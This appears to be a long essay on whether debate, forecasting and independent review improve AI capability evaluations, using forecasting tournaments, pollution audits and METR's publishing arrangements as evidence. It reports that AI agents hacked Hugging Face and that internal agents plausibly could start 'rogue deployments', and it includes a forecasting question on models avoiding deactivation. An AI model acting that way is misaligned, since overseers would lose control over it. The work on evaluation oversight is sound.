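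These experiments measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether their judgements were accurate. They support including reviewers who sincerely doubt the developer's claim when the aim is to find overlooked possibilities. They don't show that those reviewers would be right, and a well-known intelligence exercise shows how sincere critics can be wrong.

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the secret evidence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet military strength. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and studied Soviet strategic objectives. Its members already thought the CIA was too complacent, and they reported that the agency had seriously underestimated the Soviet threat.

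Team B is now widely considered to have been less accurate than the CIA on important points. For example, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. The panel's defenders reply that it was right about Soviet military doctrine, and that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up in earlier years. Both sides can be right, since a critic may correctly notice a bias and then overcorrect for it.

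Team B was independent of the CIA, had access to secret evidence and was free to disagree, all of which advocates of outside review want. But its members all leaned the same way, and no matching panel argued that the CIA had exaggerated the threat. A single case without a control group can't prove that the one-sided membership caused the errors, but it does show that critics can disagree with the original assessor while disagreeing very little with each other.

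When Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new kind of system for detecting submarines, it suggested that such a system might exist anyway. Critics of a capability evaluation often argue similarly that a model may have an ability no tester has brought out. They can be right, because elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. But if they give the same answer after every failed test, no test result could change their minds. Their claims would be easier to check if they said in advance how much a thorough but unsuccessful attempt to elicit the ability would lower their estimate.

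### Language models that read one another's forecasts

Differences between participants may matter for AI systems too. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) tested groups of three language models on 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first made a forecast alone, then read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. The median was the group's answer.

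Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same background information or different parts of it. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. The table converts their averages back into probabilities, so higher is better:

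| Models | Background information | Before deliberation | After deliberation | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same | 60.6% | 61.8% | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Different | 62.2% | 63.6% | 0.18 |
| Identical | Same | 59.2% | 58.0% | 0.14 |
| Identical | Different | 59.6% | 59.2% | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about one percentage point, which reduced their log loss by about 4%. Groups of identical models did not improve and may have become slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant under the usual correction for four tests, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0125.

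The evidence for a difference between mixed and identical groups is somewhat stronger when the models had the same information. Log loss fell by 0.020 in the mixed groups and rose by 0.020 in the identical ones. If the two results are independent, that difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, compared with about 1.1 times when the models had different information.

Mixed groups were also ahead before deliberation. When members had the same information, the groups' initial advantage in log loss was 0.024, slightly more than the 0.020 they later gained from members reading one another's forecasts. When members had different information, the initial advantage was 0.042, nearly twice the later gain of 0.022. Choosing different models therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as deliberation.

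Schneider and Schramm expected the models to forecast more accurately by pooling separate facts, but they couldn't test this properly. The background information didn't significantly improve the forecasts even before deliberation, so the models may have had little useful information to share. The experiment also allowed only one round of exchange.

Human experts differ in ways that copies of a model don't, so these results are weak evidence about human panels. They apply more directly when developers use AI to check their evaluations, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Three copies of the same model might misread a test question in the same way, and their agreement would then add little assurance.

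### Which conditions capability reviews meet

In these studies, deliberation tends to help when people first make separate estimates, disagree for real reasons, see one another's reasoning, and later learn whether they were right. Rewards for accuracy may help too, but they seem less important. The Good Judgment Project paid participants a flat fee and rewarded accuracy only with public rankings. Students in the Lorenz experiment earned money for accuracy, but their estimates still converged without improving much.

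Reviewers of AI models can easily write down their first estimates separately, much as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did with their concerns. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends basing journal peer review on the steps of the IDEA protocol, and a methodology review could do the same. Each reviewer would privately estimate the chance that the developer's verdict is wrong, read the others' reasons and estimate again. Combining the second estimates would give a more informative result than a general statement that the reviewers agree with the developer.

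AI evaluators do disagree to some extent. METR, for example, objected to much of Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6. But the field is small and its members often use the same tests, so they may interpret a score differently yet all miss the same errors in the test that produced it. The example of Team B suggests that a panel should include both people who think the developer exaggerates danger and people who think it understates it.

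Reviews also differ in how much critics and developers exchange reasons. DeepMind, for example, had no duty to answer its critics. A published review still lets other people examine the argument, but only a reply from the developer can show that a critic misunderstood how a test worked.

Feedback is the condition that capability reviews most often lack. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, after which forecasters saw their scores. A reviewer who judges that a model can't help a novice make a weapon may never find out whether they were right. Without outcomes, reviewers can't learn which of their habits lead to mistakes, and nobody can identify the best reviewers as the project identified its superforecasters. It is also impossible to calculate a Brier score for most verdicts, so the improvements measured in these experiments may not carry over to capability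 reviews.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest a way to score forecasts on questions that may take decades to answer. In their method, reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can then score the teams within days. If the rules prevent collusion and lazy guessing, each team's best strategy should be to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which usually means looking for the right answer.

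The method can't detect a mistake that both teams make. If each team puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10% and correctly predicts that the other will say 10%, both get a perfect score, even if the evidence justifies 60%. Karger and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies and want organisers to trust them only when they also help predict events that somebody can check.

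Some parts of a capability claim have checkable outcomes. Suppose a model scores 35% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 50%. Reviewers could estimate the chance that another team, with ten times as many tokens and the right to fine-tune the model, will get it above 50% within six months. The organisers could check these estimates against the team's result and, over many models, calculate Brier scores for the reviewers. The scores would measure how well each reviewer predicts the effects of better elicitation, but not how accurately they judge the danger that a score above 50% represents.

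## Whether debate has improved forecasts of AI capabilities

Organised groups of people with opposing views have also debated AI itself. Such a group can forecast a future score, such as what the best model will get on a hacking test next year. It can judge a present ability, such as whether a model that scored 35% could reach 55% with better elicitation. Or it can judge what an ability implies, such as whether a model that reaches 55% would help a criminal. Nearly all the evidence is about future scores and implications, while a capability evaluation is mostly about present ability.

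### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write persuasive arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A reward for persuasion alone would also have rewarded arguments that made those forecasts less accurate.

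Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

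| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But fast progress in language models probably explains all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

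On these questions, superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved towards the experts. But over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

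Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which requires no discussion. To find out what the debate added, researchers would have to compare each participant's accuracy before and after hearing from the other group.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not argued long enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard a good case for worrying about AI. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

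Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

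The main question was whether AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species had died out after humans arose. GPT-4 had just come out, and people outside the study may have changed their minds in the same way.

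Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right. But the full report quotes only one concerned participant making that argument, so the omission may not mean much.

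The sceptics had also kept their low estimates through the 2022 tournament, so the project began with people whom months of argument had not persuaded. Other adversarial collaborations seem to have had more effect. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These are self-reports, and the shifts weren't necessarily improvements.

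### What a finding by METR would change

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk. One of the strongest was about a capability evaluation. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The table shows this question and four others, with each group's median estimates:

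| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project reports these abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% / 5% | 21% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
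| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

If METR reported these abilities, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group's median would be 25%, so the groups would still be 24 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether METR had reported them would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

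This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics also thought METR was very unlikely to report such abilities. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views, so they and the concerned group at least agreed that evaluation results matter.

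Each group expected to learn most from its own peers. The concerned group would change its view substantially if the alignment researchers became less worried, but the median sceptic would not change their view at all. A developer that wants to reassure its critics may therefore need a reviewer those critics already trust.

Answers to the METR question also weakly suggest that the groups can move closer on a question about capabilities. The concerned group's median was 40% on an early version, when participants spent ten minutes on it, and 25% on a later version, when they spent about an hour. The sceptics' median was 1% both times, so the gap fell from 39 points to 24. But the wording had changed slightly, and the concerned participants might have lowered their estimates just because they thought for longer.

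Wording caused problems for other questions too. One asked whether researchers would publish examples of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any other goal. A participant complained that the forecast depended almost entirely on who would judge what counted. The vague wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity causes the same difficulty.

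### Forecasts made without a debate

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest survey asked people to predict how much AI would improve that year. The 421 respondents answered separately. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the technology's progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

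| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

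Two median forecasts were nearly exact, and only the hacking forecast was badly wrong. Epoch suspects that some respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny.

A forecast can predict a benchmark score accurately and still misjudge the models' ability if the benchmark is faulty. The respondents predicted the FrontierMath score to within a point, but many of the benchmark's problems were faulty. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because faulty tasks lowered the scores, not because the models improved less than expected.

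The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill. Their largest error was on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, where many had doubted that models would give novices meaningful help.

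The respondents looked only a year ahead and already knew about o3, whereas the tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022 for outcomes up to three years away, so the comparison doesn't show that people forecast AI better without debating. People who forecast without a structured debate have underestimated AI too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions on a public forecasting site and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and did only slightly better than chance overall.

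The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts called LEAP. In 2026, it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Outside criticism has already improved how the Institute reports the panel's views. One question asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute wrongly presented this as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after a reader known as titotal objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The correction let readers interpret the forecasts correctly but did not change them.

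### Which results carry over to capability evaluation

The results on future scores are most useful for deciding when to test. A developer that expects its next model to stay below a threshold shouldn't skip the test on that basis, because forecasters have often underestimated progress. The tournament results support combining many people's forecasts, but don't show whether forecasters should debate first.

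The adversarial collaboration is more informative about how people judge the consequences of an ability. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at the cognitive part of nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Yet their final estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. Capability reviewers might similarly agree that a model can troubleshoot laboratory work but disagree about whether that makes an attack more likely. Their disagreement would probably be smaller, because the effect of one model on novices this year is a much narrower question than the fate of humanity by 2100.

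We can't use a good forecasting record to decide whose view of the implications to trust, because the tournament found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree about risk. The review calls for experts to make clear whether they differ over facts, theories or values. In capability reviews, that would be more useful than a consensus that hides the difference.

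None of these projects tested whether debate improves judgements of present ability. Their failure to reach agreement is weak evidence that it wouldn't, because people who disagree about what a model can do now can run another test instead of waiting until 2100. CAIS, for example, closed most of the gap between its programming scores and OpenAI's by rerunning the test with OpenAI's harness.

When a debate is about a model's present abilities, its most valuable result may be an agreement on which test to run. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 60% chance that a model exceeds a danger threshold, while the developer says 10%. They agree to fine-tune the model, give it ten times as many tokens, and test it. If it exceeds the threshold, both will say 90%. If it doesn't, the critic will say 20% and the developer 5%. Their 50-point gap will shrink to zero in the first case and to 15 points in the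 second. These estimates are consistent if the critic thinks the model has about a 57% chance of passing the test and the developer thinks it has about a 6% chance.

### What a fair comparison would need

Every participant in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration took part in the debate. The Institute also surveyed educated members of the public, who were much less accurate on the tournament's questions, but they lacked the superforecasters' records and the experts' knowledge. Researchers in the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned similar people to work alone or in teams, but their questions were about world events.

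A comparable experiment on AI would recruit people from both camps, record their estimates and randomly divide them into three groups. One would debate opponents, another would read the opponents' written arguments without replying, and the last would spend the same time studying alone. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the exchange itself, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the opponents' arguments. All three groups would need the same deadlines, because a release like GPT-4 can change everybody's estimates. The researchers should score both individual forecasts and each group's combined forecast, since debate can improve one while making the other worse.

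The questions would have to be about present abilities and resolve within months, such as whether another team can get a model to score above a threshold with better elicitation. The experiment would also need several separate panels of each kind, because people who debate together influence one another and don't count as independent observations.

A test of whether debate improves forecasts would need many questions. If debate lowered the Brier score by 0.03, and the difference between two panels' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, researchers would need about 200 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would probably need more, because the questions may not be independent: a single new elicitation technique could change the answers to dozens of them at once. The questions should also cover several models and kinds of ability.

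## How the reviewer's appointment and pay affect findings

Outside reviewers of a company's claims may still depend on the company for money, access or permission to publish. Nobody has measured how much this dependence distorts AI evaluations, but economists have studied the same problem in a large randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors who wanted to be hired again

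Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have needed an annual environmental audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its air and water emissions, and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

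The ordinary system had safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could disqualify an auditor who filed a false report. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, and the regulator gave most reports only a token review. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 ($480) on average. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

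The researchers randomly put about half of the factories under new rules:

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20% without warning |
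| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories audited under the ordinary rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each set of rules with an independent measurement.

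### What happened to false reports and to pollution

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. A false reading in that range lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

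The next table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the new rules are calculated from the researchers' estimates, so they are approximate.

| | Auditors: within the limit | Colleges: within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors. Part of that difference may have arisen because factories under the new rules were somewhat cleaner by then. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing each firm's readings with the colleges', the difference was in the same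 direction but less certain (p = 0.12).

AI researchers could look for a similar cluster of scores just below a danger threshold. A single score there proves nothing, since honest testing will sometimes produce one. Dozens of scores just below the threshold and hardly any just above it would be suspicious, but developers would have to publish their thresholds before anyone could check.

Factories polluted less when auditors reported their pollution accurately. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because water pollution fell. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories under the ordinary rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

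The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports worked because the regulator was ready to act on those that showed the worst pollution. Similarly, an honest finding that an AI model is dangerous would change little if the developer could release the model anyway without consequences.

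### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because every factory under the new rules got all of them at once. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they thought some would fail alone. Auditors might take a higher fee and still report falsely if nobody checked their work. Rechecks might achieve little if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient.

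There is some non-randomised evidence on individual parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new rules but not under the ordinary ones. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, unless something else changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that, under the ordinary rules, audit firms reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of their clients.

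So an AI evaluator who only stops taking the company's money can't expect the full improvement seen in Gujarat. Rechecking a random 20% of the work may also help less in AI. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be. But an AI evaluator may produce only one important verdict on a model, and at the same rate it would have only a 20% chance of being rechecked.

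The accuracy bonus would also need more thought, because a second AI test may repeat the original test's mistake, whereas a second water sample measures the truth fairly directly. If an auditor and a rechecker both used weak elicitation and measured 35% on a dangerous-capability test where the model could reach 55%, a bonus for agreement would reward both in full. A better rule would reduce the auditor's fee when another team gets a much higher score without leaked answers or cheating, which would give the auditor a reason to try harder.

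Duflo and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to other industries or countries, and might weaken over time if the rechecking colleges began to collude with the auditors. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the people an auditor depends on can change what it reports, even when the auditor works for a separate firm.

### Sponsored drug trials and official car tests

Drug research offers evidence from many more cases, but without random assignment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined studies that had compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. For example, if half of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the sponsored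 ones would.

Some of this gap may be harmless, because companies may pay mainly for trials of products they expect to work. But they may also compare a product with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The sponsored studies did at least as well on standard checks such as blinding, so careless measurement doesn't seem to explain the gap. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. An AI company could influence an evaluation in the same ways, by choosing a favourable test or reading too much into an accurate score, and a reviewer who only reran the test would miss both.

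Making the tester independent also doesn't correct a flawed test, and European car testing is an example. Before Europe introduced a new test in 2017, carmakers could choose and pay the organisation that measured a new model's official fuel consumption. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel use. It found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2016. Much of the gap arose because the laboratory test was less demanding than normal driving and its rules let manufacturers prepare cars to get better results. An independent laboratory following the same rules would have reproduced much of the error.

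Outsiders exposed the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars by using a different test from the official one. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen later admitted that its software detected the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The researchers needed freedom to choose their own method as well as independence from Volkswagen.

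### What companies let METR publish

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. But it works with unreleased models and confidential documents, and it usually accepts conditions in return. The conditions have varied:

| METR's work | The company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
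| Review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | OpenAI had to approve the post | One reference to an early draft |
| Review of Anthropic's claim about automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic had a general veto | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No right to approve the report, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw | Some supporting details |

METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. When METR explained OpenAI's response in its gpt-oss review, it originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to delete this reference. METR did so and kept its conclusions, but readers can't find out what OpenAI changed.

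Anthropic's veto had no visible effect on METR's review of the claim about automated research. But an evaluator who knows the company could block the whole review may write more cautiously, so a lack of redactions doesn't prove the veto made no difference.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to independent publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote a public report on the industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR said this arrangement gave it more editorial independence than it had in earlier work with developers.

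The terms still favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as the company withdrew before approving any confidential information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether another developer started the process and withdrew. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to withdraw, the remaining results would make the industry look safer than it was. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

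METR was unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It required a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction and tried to avoid prompting comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A good editor might have cut such claims anyway, so the damage was probably small. But the admission shows that an evaluator with no fee at stake can still risk losing the company's future cooperation.

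Under these conditions, METR still reported that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It added that the agents could not have made such deployments very hard to stop. The greater editorial freedom was not permanent. In June, a month after the report appeared, METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

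### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident.

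Two of the three linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

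OpenAI disputes this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, whose unnamed sources said the alleged breach included giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

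OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts may be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator find the truth. Even if the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may become more cautious if they don't know which conversations are allowed. In a post that CNBC (2026) quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, but nobody seems to have surveyed them.

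Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to provide.

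Apollo's terms are clearer than most about what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence weakens the report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Readers would at least know that something was missing, which they wouldn't if OpenAI could withdraw material without disclosure.

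The rule on conversations still gives OpenAI considerable control. If an employee told Apollo that the company had run a test five times and reported the lowest score, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof before publishing the claim. The rule could block a false rumour or a true disclosure, so its effect on accuracy depends largely on whether Apollo can get the underlying records. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

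### Who chooses and who pays

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. He asked whether an auditor's business would dry up after an unfavourable report. The answer depends on who pays and also on who chooses the evaluator, as this comparison with Gujarat suggests:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What an unfavourable report could cost the evaluator |
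|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary rules | The factory | Future fees |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | No fees, if it is accurate |
| An AI company pays | The company | Fees and other business |
| Donors pay | The evaluator, if the company lets it in | Future access |
| A pooled fund pays | The fund | Little, if companies must contribute |
| The government pays | The government | Little, if officials want the truth |

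Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture most resembles the ordinary rules in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays for its work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead that work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators with this kind of access should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

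Accenture is large enough that it may care more about its reputation than about Anthropic's fee. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can keep auditors honest, particularly in a market with only a few big firms, but they say recent American experience suggests that reputation isn't reliable without oversight. Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron. Anthropic says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

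### Money from donors

A reviewer funded by donations does not need a fee from the developer, but still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. However, METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.

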